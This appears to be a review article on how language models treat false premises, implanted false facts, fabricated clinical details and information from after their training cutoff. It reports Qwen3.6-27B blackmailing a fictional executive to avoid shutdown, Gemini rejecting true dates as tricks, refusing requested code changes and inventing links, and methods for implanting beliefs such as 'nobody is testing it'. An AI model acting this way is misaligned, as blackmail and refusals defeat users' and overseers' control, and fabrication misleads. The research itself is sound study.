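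*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited Apple's on-device model, which has roughly three billion parameters and is available to app developers. The model confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something nonexistent. Three other small models did so on 7.3% to 26.4% of the questions, so small models aren't all equally susceptible to false premises. Apple's model declined 30.9% of the false-premise questions but only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones, which suggests that it can partly tell the two apart but that its threshold for declining is far too high.

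The model's stated confidence was close to 99% whether its answer was right or wrong, so it didn't help identify errors. Asking the same question several times worked better. When Pandey and colleagues withheld any answer on which repeated attempts disagreed, confident inventions fell from 75% in that test to 3%. The model tends to repeat the same answer when it has stored the fact and to vary its answer when it is making one up. The method would probably be less effective against a false description in the prompt, because every attempt could copy the same false detail.

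Pressure from the user adds to the effect. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes tests of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek. A chatbot that correctly denies that a film contains a certain scene may change its answer when the user nudges it, and then describe the nonexistent scene. In the tests, the five chatbots differed in how easily they changed their answers.

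### Why a name is weaker evidence than a description

PhantomBench's prompts contain a name and a question but no description, so it does not directly measure how far models trust descriptions. A bare name is weaker evidence that something exists than a full description, but it is still some evidence, because people mostly ask about things they have come across. If nine in ten of the unfamiliar names in users' questions belonged to something real, a model that assumed each one existed would be right 90% of the time, but any definition it made up would still almost always be wrong. A sensible answer would be that the thing may exist but the model has no information about it. PhantomBench would count that answer as abstaining.

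A description gives the model details to repeat, so the likely error changes from making things up to believing too much. How often a model makes the first error can't be used to calculate how often it will make the second. A model that declines to define entermolecule chemistry might accept the first web page that defines it, while one that freely makes up a definition might add nothing to the page's account once it has the page to read.

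PhantomBench shows how little a model's memory can help with an unfamiliar name. Jung and Gonen compared invented names with real ones that appear in Dolma no more than 15 times. Across models and questions, abstention on the invented names correlated strongly with abstention on these rare names (0.78, where 1 is perfect) and much less with abstention on common ones (0.31). A real product newer than the training cutoff should be even harder to tell from a fake, because the model has seen neither name.

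### Fabricated details in clinical notes

For a 2025 study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 300 fictional patient cases that looked ordinary except that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to six leading models. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* says that the models routinely elaborated on the fake detail, in 50% to 82.7% of cases depending on the model, according to Medical Economics (2025).

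HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports that one chatbot described the invented Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. These are typical symptoms of meningitis, so the chatbot seems to have attached a familiar illness to an unfamiliar name. The models made up the disease from cases that gave its name and a clinical setting that made the name seem credible.

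A mention in a doctor's notes is stronger evidence that something exists than models receive in PhantomBench. Doctors' notes are supposed to describe real diseases, so a human reader who had never heard of Casper-Lew Syndrome might also assume it was real, though few doctors would go on to list its symptoms.

After testing false names, Omar and colleagues tested false advice in a second study, published in February 2026. They used real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases that doctors had written and checked. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, they put each claim to the models once in neutral wording and ten times with a named fallacy, such as circular reasoning or a slippery slope. HealthExec and Reuters both give the number of models as 20, but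 the hospital's own account, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives it as nine.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false claims about 32% of the time overall. They accepted almost 47% of those in the discharge summaries and 9% of those in Reddit posts. They also agreed more often when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the advice. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while others accepted up to 63.6% of the false claims.

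Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 47% and 9% probably overstates the effect of professional formatting, because the claims themselves also differed. The Reddit claims were common myths, and the models' training data probably contained many debunkings of them, whereas the researchers had made up the hospital recommendations. Testing the same claims in both formats would separate the effect of the format from that of the claim.

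Some of the gap would also be reasonable in a careful reader, because hospital notes are right more often than anonymous posts and are therefore stronger evidence. But that applies to notes that really come from a hospital, and the models saw only text that looked as if it did. Nearly everything in these summaries was genuine except the one false sentence the researchers had added, and the genuine text made that sentence more believable without providing any evidence for it. The same could happen if somebody inserted a false line into an accurate product manual.

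Many of the claims in the second study concerned familiar things, so the models had relevant knowledge. One summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this advice, although they had presumably learned enough medicine to reject it. The models had no such knowledge to check invented terms against, which may be why the average in the 2025 study was about twice as high. However, the two studies used different models and scored different behavior, so their figures are not directly comparable.

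All these rates count every error equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object to this in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models on 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which name something nonexistent. They point out that a clinician acting on a fabricated treatment protocol has quite different consequences from one relying on a fabricated citation, even though both errors raise the rate by the same amount.

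### What a warning changes

In the 2025 study, Omar and colleagues also ran every case with an extra line reminding the model that some of the information might be inaccurate. This reduced the average error rate from 66% to 44%, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. GPT-4o improved more, from 53% to 23%, according to Medical Economics. Klang said the errors were cut "nearly in half", but the average fell by only a third.

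A later study led by Mount Sinai found a benefit of similar relative size on a different problem. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that brief reminders to verify or escalate a request cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 open models, with 19 of the 20 improving. The cases contained unsafe instructions rather than invented facts, so they tested whether models follow bad instructions more than whether they believe false claims.

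A warning lowers the model's initial confidence in everything in the document, but the model still has to work out which detail is false. It can detect an invented disease only by not recognizing the name, and it wouldn't recognize a real disease first described after its training cutoff either. A fall from 66% to 44% is therefore an improvement only if the model mainly doubts fake terms. Testing this would require adding the same warning to cases that contain real but very rare terms, much as Jung and Gonen checked their models on real names.

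### Bixonimania, a disease with a paper trail

Web search seems to be a better remedy, but only while nobody has published a page about the invented thing. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots that search the web before answering often abstain when asked about invented names, probably because the search finds nothing.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition that she attributed to blue light from screens. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts appeared on March 15, 2024, followed by two preprints (research papers that no journal has reviewed) on April 26 and May 6. The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. Their lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that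 all of it was made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discolored eyelids.

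This is a case report with one invented disease, no control condition and a handful of quoted answers, so it can't show how often this happens. It is also hard to tell how information about the disease reached each model. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to get the disease into the models' training data. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that commercial models learn from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and that she planted the disease's name where the archive would pick it up. But she also mentions that today's chatbots take in live information from the internet.

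The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from web search. Copilot answered less than seven weeks after the first blog posts appeared, and developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a released model. Unless Copilot answered in the last days of April, it could have found only the blog posts. Nobody has confirmed that search was the source by testing the same models with search switched off.

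Copilot's remark may not have depended on either route. It contains nothing specific to the planted texts, and a model that had never seen the word could have said the same of any disease name in a question, as the PhantomBench models did. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that the texts reached the model, provided the user hadn't mentioned blue light first. The answers to people who described only their symptoms are the strongest evidence, because those users never supplied the name. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions to them, and suggested bixonimania only after ruling those out.

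What could have stopped the error depends on how the chatbots got the information. If they found the preprints through search, the sentence admitting the hoax may have been in the context, and a model that considered the whole document could have rejected the claim without any knowledge of dermatology. If the search tool returned only a title or an excerpt, the model might never have received that sentence. The preprint server has since removed both papers, and a search today also returns articles about the hoax. Neither change alters a model that learned the false claim in training, which would remain until the developer edited or replaced the model.

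Some researchers were fooled as well and cited the preprints in their papers, and a peer-reviewed journal article described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the chatbots treat the condition as more credible. The article looked like independent confirmation to a reader who counts sources, although it rested entirely on the hoax.

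## Repeating a claim versus believing it

Suppose a user pastes in a manufacturer's page that calls a new sensor waterproof, and the model writes a product listing that also calls it waterproof. The model may be treating the claim as true, or it may only be matching the page and what the user seems to want. The listing would read the same either way. A persuasion score can't distinguish these cases because it measures how much an answer changes, not why it changes.

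Whether a model repeats a claim or believes it can affect what it does later. Suppose a maker's page describes a sensor as waterproof, but a test then finds water inside the casing. A model that was only repeating the page can drop the claim, while one that believes it may explain the water away. Agents also write notes for their own later steps or for other agents. If an agent writes "the maker calls the sensor waterproof" rather than "the sensor is waterproof", the next reader can see who made the claim and decide whether to trust them.

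A model's stated beliefs don't reliably predict what it will do. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions, and compared their stated positions and choices of action before and after. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its action in 40.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% and its action in 40.0%. The same text can therefore change a model's words and its actions by different amounts, though these rates don't carry over to product descriptions because the debates were about matters of opinion.

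### Useful in a task, abandoned in an argument

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps it when challenged, and whether its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) resemble those for genuine knowledge.

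Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, by three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For model editing, they overwrote the stored fact in the model's weights. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, papers and textbook passages that treated the fact as true.

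One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Both the prompted model and the document-trained model usually relied on the false facts, except the most blatant ones, while the edited model mostly didn't. An observer who saw only the finished work would have had trouble telling whether a fact was in the prompt or trained into the weights.

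Slocum and colleagues challenged both the prompted model and the document-trained model. They told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the document-trained model generally kept it unless the claim contradicted basic science or history.

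Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't change the model's underlying belief. Their results fit that conclusion, but a model that follows its latest instruction would also give up a prompted fact when asked to ignore what it was taught. A model that holds to a claim when challenged may still not believe it consistently. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

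### Acting on a fact without naming its source

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make models believe facts stated in a prompt as deeply as facts learned from training on documents. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, such as that nobody is testing it, but retraining a model for each one is slow. Sutradhar and Roger therefore trained a single model to believe any fact that appears in a marked field of its system prompt.

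Their bank of 10,280 false facts, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, has the same four classes that Slocum and colleagues used.

| Class | What the fact conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Strong, common knowledge | Light is slower than sound in air |
| Subtle | Expert knowledge only | Newton's *Principia* originally gave the second law as F = ma |
| Before the cutoff | The record of a real event | CERN announced the Higgs boson in 2012 with a mass of 122.5 GeV/c² |
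| After the cutoff | No event the model has learned about | In March 2026, CERN announced a "chrono force" that acts only on very fast particles |

According to Sutradhar and Roger, the model has no prior belief to overcome about facts from after its training cutoff. This is true of the event itself, but the model may still have prior beliefs about what the event involves. For example, a model trained on no news from March 2026 has still learned enough physics to treat a chrono force as unlikely.

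The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. Another model judges each response, including the written reasoning before the answer. A response that contains a phrase such as "the provided facts say" counts as a failure, even if it then uses the fact.

On simple questions, the original model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of 0.09. A separate test with 80 facts helps explain the low rate. The original model went along with the false fact in 30% of responses, but it usually cited the prompt as the source when it did. It went along without citing the prompt in only 8% of responses. On tasks that required the model to use the fact indirectly, it cited the prompt almost every time it went along.

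To raise the belief rate, Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about many different facts. Each document followed a system prompt containing its fact, so the model learned to write as if the fact in the prompt were true. On facts not used in training, the belief rate was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, a rise of roughly 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. The trained model presented the facts as its own knowledge. For example, when the prompt contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, the model's reasoning introduced it with "I remember".

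The result is weaker outside this setting. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts after similar training, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2 because it kept citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger attribute most of its apparent belief to following the field.

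They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it makes the measure harder to trust, since the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. The measure can be badly misleading. In one failed run, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, yet its belief rate rose to a perfect 1.0.

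Another of their experiments compares a fact with an instruction more directly. Qwen3.6-27B handled email in a fictional office and could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. After both stages of training, it blackmailed the executive in 11 of 60 runs when it had no stated goal. This rose to 23 when a system prompt gave it the goal of putting results above ethics, but only to 14 when the same goal appeared in the marked field as a fact about the assistant. The samples are small, but the model seems to have treated text differently when it was phrased as an order.

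### Facts from after the cutoff

For three of the four classes of fact, the model trained to believe its prompt came close to models trained on one particular fact, at least on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. For after-cutoff facts, it fell short in every test of indirect use. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no knowledge of events after its cutoff, so it attributes them to the text in front of it.

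Researchers who want to implant a belief count it as a failure when a model attributes a claim to its source instead of stating it as fact, but users should want this from an assistant. If a user asks about a phone released last month, the model should say that the maker claims it charges in five minutes. The belief rate doesn't count this answer as belief, so a low score can be a good sign when the subject is new. But a low score doesn't prove that the model is cautious, because a model can name its source and still write code that depends on the claim. If the claim is false, the code will fail whether or not the model named its source.

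Slocum and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama. When they asked open questions about events after its cutoff, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time, saying that the event was too recent. Document training cut the refusal rate to 20%. When the unmodified model did answer, it often agreed with the false version even though nobody had implanted it. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising. The model had no record of them, so it went by what was likely, which favored the false versions, in which the events had not happened.

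### Looking for the word "false" inside the model

Because a model can learn to hide its source, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A model processes text in a stack of layers, each revising the activations from the one before. For a given layer, the lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many texts. It ranks these words in a list, which can include words the model never produces. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading suspicious search results, and the list showed that it had recognized them as a prompt injection, which is text planted to take control of a model.

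Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words were on a list of 50 English and Chinese words related to falsity, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", and averaged the count over the middle layers. Just after the original model had read a false fact in the field, this falsity readout was 0.534, or about one such word in every two top-ten lists. For true facts it was 0.007. In the model trained to believe its prompt, the readout was 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. In a model trained on a single false fact, it was 0.006 for that fact but 0.324 for other false ones.

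The original model distinguished false facts from true ones even though it sometimes went along with the false ones, and training nearly erased the distinction. Sutradhar and Roger take this as a sign that the trained model doesn't register the facts as false. To check that the lens still worked, they fitted a new one to each trained model and got the same result.

Another possible explanation is that the training only made the model less ready to say "false". The lens measures what a model is disposed to say, and the thousands of training documents never called the prompt's fact false. The readout also fell, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, for false statements in an ordinary system prompt outside the field. Before reinforcement learning, the trained model kept a false fact through two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but the readout for a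 fact had almost no correlation with how often the model kept it (0.03). After reinforcement learning, there was a moderate correlation in the expected direction (−0.37).

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete, partly because it covers only concepts that match a single token. It is also a poor guide to what a model believes about new products. If a model has never read about a sensor, the lens may show no falsity words for a false statement about it because the model has learned nothing that contradicts the statement. A low readout can therefore mean either that the model accepts the statement or that it doesn't know enough to judge it.

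### Truth probes and the part a model is playing

Other researchers look for belief with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. A linear probe finds a direction in activation space along which true statements lie toward one end and false ones toward the other.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. It classified most falsehoods implanted by prompting as true and the facts they replaced as false, although models gave up the same kind of prompted belief when challenged. In a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones implanted by document training, including every after-cutoff fact.

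Slocum and colleagues treat the detectable difference as a sign that the prompted model "knows" the statements are false, but they caution that a difference in activations need not mean disbelief. They found that one strict probe responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed. Their synthetic documents also contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, which could have made the implanted facts easier to detect.

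The answers a probe classifies as true can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. Factual and nonfactual answers then switched places along the direction that had separated them. They then trained a more robust probe that included opposite-day examples, and replayed longer conversations in which the model appeared to claim consciousness or spiritual powers. Basic science facts stayed roughly in place, but answers about the conversation's topic flipped. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the answers flipped back and forth with each speaker.

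They attribute this to role play rather than a change in what the model knows, since a belief would be unlikely to reverse with every turn. Role play would also explain why the standard probe classified the prompted falsehoods as true, because the probe may measure which answer fits the role the model is playing. The flips were much weaker when the model had only written a story that was clearly fiction. Merely reading a product page may also have a weaker effect, but giving several answers based on the page is more like the conversations that caused large flips.

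*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model uses a premise when it judges a conclusion. Given that four children are playing in water, the model should conclude that the children are wet. It might assume the premise because the text states it, or rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. Similarly, when judging whether rain will damage the sensor, a model might assume the sensor is waterproof because the text describes it that way, or first estimate whether it is.

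In four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, relevant premises changed the probe's estimate of the conclusion, but unrelated ones often did too. A shift in the estimate after a model reads a description is therefore weak evidence that the model accepted the description. When Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's activations along the probe's direction, the estimate for the conclusion also moved, which suggests that the direction plays some causal part in the model's inferences.

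### When unfamiliar statements unsettle familiar facts

Going along with claims about unfamiliar things can also affect what a model says about familiar ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 21 open models. The researchers put 100 statements in the prompt, then asked the model to judge a separate true statement as true, false or neither. Some prompts used well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the cartoon city where SpongeBob lives. Others used invented names, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

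The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the added text but no longer accepted with it. For city locations, the median rate was 51% to 53% after invented statements and 17% to 27% after fiction. For word meanings, it was 49% to 67% after invented statements and 29% to 34% after fiction. The models most often stopped accepting statements that were ambiguous, technical or obscure.

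A manual for a new product also contains many unfamiliar names, so it might make a model less likely to affirm related facts. But few manuals resemble a list of 100 sentences such as "Dostab is a scencer". Such a list might reasonably lead a model to treat ordinary facts as no longer applicable and choose "neither", which counts as a retraction.

Dies and colleagues also report retraction rates below 8% when they used probes instead of prompts. This experiment doesn't test whether the models kept their beliefs internally while giving different answers, because the probe version put no extra statements in front of the model. Instead, they retrained the probe with the invented or fictional statements labeled as true and checked whether it still classified the real facts correctly. The low rates show that the activations for real facts are easy to separate from the rest, but they don't show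 what happens to those activations after a model reads 100 strange claims.

### Memory heads and context heads

Other research looks for the parts of a model that determine whether its answer follows the prompt or its memory. Much of it concerns attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to the position where the model is predicting the next word. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 1,200 of them.

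Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital. By blocking parts of the network one at a time, they traced the answer through three stages. Early layers build up information about the words in the prompt, later layers pass the question to the final position, and attention heads in the later layers then retrieve an answer. What they call memory heads retrieve "Paris" from the weights, while context heads copy "Rome" from the prompt.

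If each head had a fixed job, a developer could control how much a model trusts its prompt by switching off one group of heads. This seemed to work on questions about capitals. Switching off context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models, and switching off memory heads raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

The division did not hold when the false claim took up a whole paragraph. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) used one-line claims to identify the four strongest memory heads in Google's Gemma 2B, then tested those heads on coherent passages. Two of the four switched roles. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the short claim but lowered it by 0.17 with the long one. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry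 information from both memory and the prompt at once, and that a head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers.

The effects of changing several heads can also cancel out. With a coherent false passage in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues instead propose a method that uses only heads that help in every kind of conflict they tested. It runs the model twice, recording those heads' outputs on the first run and adding scaled copies on the second.

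These experiments explain how "Paris" or "Rome" comes to be the next word, but not whether the model believes that Rome is the capital. The same heads could produce "Rome" in a model that was playing along with the user and in one that had accepted the false claim. The experiments also depend on the model having a remembered answer, and Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false claim. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models named none of the authors correctly when asked about a set of books with no false claim in the prompt. These models also almost never gave the correct author when the prompt named a false one, but that was no sign of trust in the prompt, because they had no correct answer to remember. A model reading about a product released after its cutoff also has no remembered answer.

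## When models reject true descriptions of new things

A model with no remembered answer about a new product can still reject a true description of it, because the description may conflict with the model's general picture of the world up to its training cutoff. Even the date can conflict with that picture, since descriptions of new products often include one from after the cutoff.

### Gemini 3 and the missing year

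Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* retells the account he posted on X. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results from 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes. It described "dead giveaways" in the images, although the news in them was real.

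Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to switch on the model's Google Search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date and the headlines, accepted them and apologized. He had already shown it search results, so the main difference was that the model now fetched them itself. Results from a search tool are better evidence than a screenshot because they are harder for a user to forge.

Search didn't remove the problem entirely. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a February blog post by someone who used several models at work, quotes the reasoning text that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before its answers. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the US Department of War, but its reasoning had treated the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they carried 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. Its reasoning about the best language models described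 two real products, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, as fictional. On a question about the vice president hosting a show, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it. The blogger found the final answers nearly always reasonable, but the model took a lot of time and text to reach them.

In programming work, the same mistake did more damage. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, raoul describes showing the model a picture of a log with a correct 2026 date. The model took the date for a bug, tried to fix it, and would not accept the changes raoul had requested. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Google's coding agent offered to add references to a website and made up every link. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several current links.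 Users had complained about the previous version too. According to one post in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model treated anything newer than its knowledge as a typo or a mistake.

People post on forums when something goes wrong, so these reports show that the error occurs but not how often. Nobody appears to have published a rate for Gemini 3 or for the leading models released since.

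### How the cutoff becomes the present

The reports fit a simple sequence. The model treats the end of its training data as the present, so when it processes a description of something with a later date, it treats that thing as impossible. It then treats the description as, for example, an error, a trick or a hypothetical scenario, and either rejects it, as in Karpathy's case, or goes along with it as a pretense, as in the blogger's.

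Bayes' rule shows why more evidence may not convince a model. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the year is 2026, and a news page from 2026 is 100 times as likely to turn up if the year really is 2026. After reading the page, the model should put the odds at only 1 to 100. Further pages from the same user add little, because one person could have forged them all.

Models reject true descriptions of new things because they start out treating such things as too unlikely. Gemini 3 came out at least ten months after its training data ended. A model in use should therefore expect the date to be later than its training data suggests, and expect to encounter products that aren't in that data.

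The reasoning text shows part of this sequence. The model gave the 2026 dates as a reason for doubt, and it listed a miscalibrated clock and a test among the possible explanations. It also counted the current date in its prompt as evidence of a test. But the text may not show what determined the answers, which were mostly right even when the model called the evidence fictional in its reasoning. The reason it suspected a test can also only be guessed. Developers test models on invented scenarios and train them to resist false text planted in documents, and either practice could have made the model more likely to suspect one.

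*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured the first step, treating the training cutoff as the present, in open models. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checked which verb forms were likely to come next. A model that continues with "was" places the year in the past, while "is" or "will" places it in the present or future. The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely. In 13 models without assistant training, the implied present was on average 0.85 years away from the training cutoff.

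Models with assistant training can also answer when asked for the current year, and they tend to give one close to their cutoff. The training examples largely determine which year they give. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in those examples by a fixed number, the model's answer shifted by about the same amount.

Many models also give a cutoff for themselves that is too early, which makes even more existing things seem to belong to the future. In *LLMLagBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while its developer gave January 2025. The gap was larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave September 2022 instead of April 2024.

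### Telling the model what year it is

Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers, recommends adding "Remember it is 2026 this year" to the instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, along with the model's knowledge cutoff date of January 2025. It also advises enabling search when a model may need recent facts.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a similar instruction with 351 different years, from 1900 to 2250. A small model trained specifically on such instructions stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Its implied present stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the year in the instruction. The larger Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, and its tenses matched that year 53.3% of the time. Most of the years tested were far from the present, so a correction of a year or two may work better. The experiment also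 did not measure trust, so it doesn't show whether a model with the wrong implied present is more likely to doubt a true news report.

Another of Google's suggested instructions goes to the opposite extreme, telling the model to treat the supplied text as the absolute limit of truth and not to use its own knowledge. A model that obeyed would accept a false product description as readily as the new date.

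Search can also fail when little has been written about a subject. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a language model that judged videos by their content and flagged a real construction accident as fake because the injury seemed improbable. It also treated February 29, 2024, a leap day, as a date that didn't exist. A second system could search for evidence, but it treated finding none as proof that an event had not happened. Such a system could reject a true description of a small company's new product because no journalist had covered it yet.

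### Changes to a programming language

Programming interfaces change often, so a model's memory of them is regularly out of date. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested whether models adjust when told of such a change in the prompt. They had three of Meta's Llama 3 models solve Python exercises and recorded the functions and operators in each solution. They then gave the model the same exercise again with a notice about a function or operator it had used. The notice said either that the function or operator had been removed or that the function had an identical replacement under a new name. Some notices referred to the latest version of Python and others to an imaginary language like it.

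The table gives the percentage of solutions that followed the notice.

| Model size (parameters) | Function removed | Function replaced | Operator removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.1 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 3 billion | 15.6 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 8 billion | 17.4 | 25.7 | 10.6 |

Most of the time, the models kept using what the notice had ruled out. Another 13.8% of the largest model's solutions to the replacement task contained both the old function and the new one. When the largest model followed a notice that a function was gone, its code passed the tests about 81% of the time, but this fell to 55% when the notice also named a replacement.

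Some of this resistance was reasonable. Bae and colleagues invented the changes, so it was correct to doubt that Python had abolished the plus sign. Programmers also call a function "deprecated" when it still works but should no longer be used, so the old function might still have run in the replacement task. Neither reason applies to the imaginary language, where the notice was a rule of the exercise, but Bae and colleagues don't report the results for that wording separately.

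The larger models followed the notices more often but accepted false capital cities less often. The smallest model accepted a false capital 47.7% of the time and the largest 0.5%. A larger model may have learned the capitals more strongly and also be better at changing how it writes code. Attributing the false capital to an announcement by the country's president lowered the smallest model's acceptance rate to 16.8%.

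Bae and colleagues also trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether it was relying on the prompt or on memory. The probes were nearly always right in the later layers on the kind of task they were trained on. When probes trained on factual questions were applied to code, their accuracy was close to chance (50%) in most layers. The paper's headline figure of 80.65% comes from the best layer of the largest model. In one layer of the middle-sized model, accuracy was 28%. A developer who wanted to use probes to detect outdated code would therefore probably have to train them on code.

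Steering, which means shifting the model's activations to change its answer, was weaker still. Bae and colleagues tried to steer the largest model toward the notice in cases where it was not already following the notice. This worked on 10.5% of one set of exercises and 5.7% of another. Steering toward memory worked more often, at 26.1% and 20.0%, but that makes a model less likely to accept new information.

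### Correct definitions that models reject

Models can also reject true technical text about things that aren't new. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from a 2017 international standard and made a false version of each. They deleted a phrase from 2,678 definitions, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter", and replaced important words in the other 1,940. They asked six models, or versions of models, whether each definition was correct.

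| Model | Correct definitions accepted (%) | Falsified definitions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3 | 96.2 |

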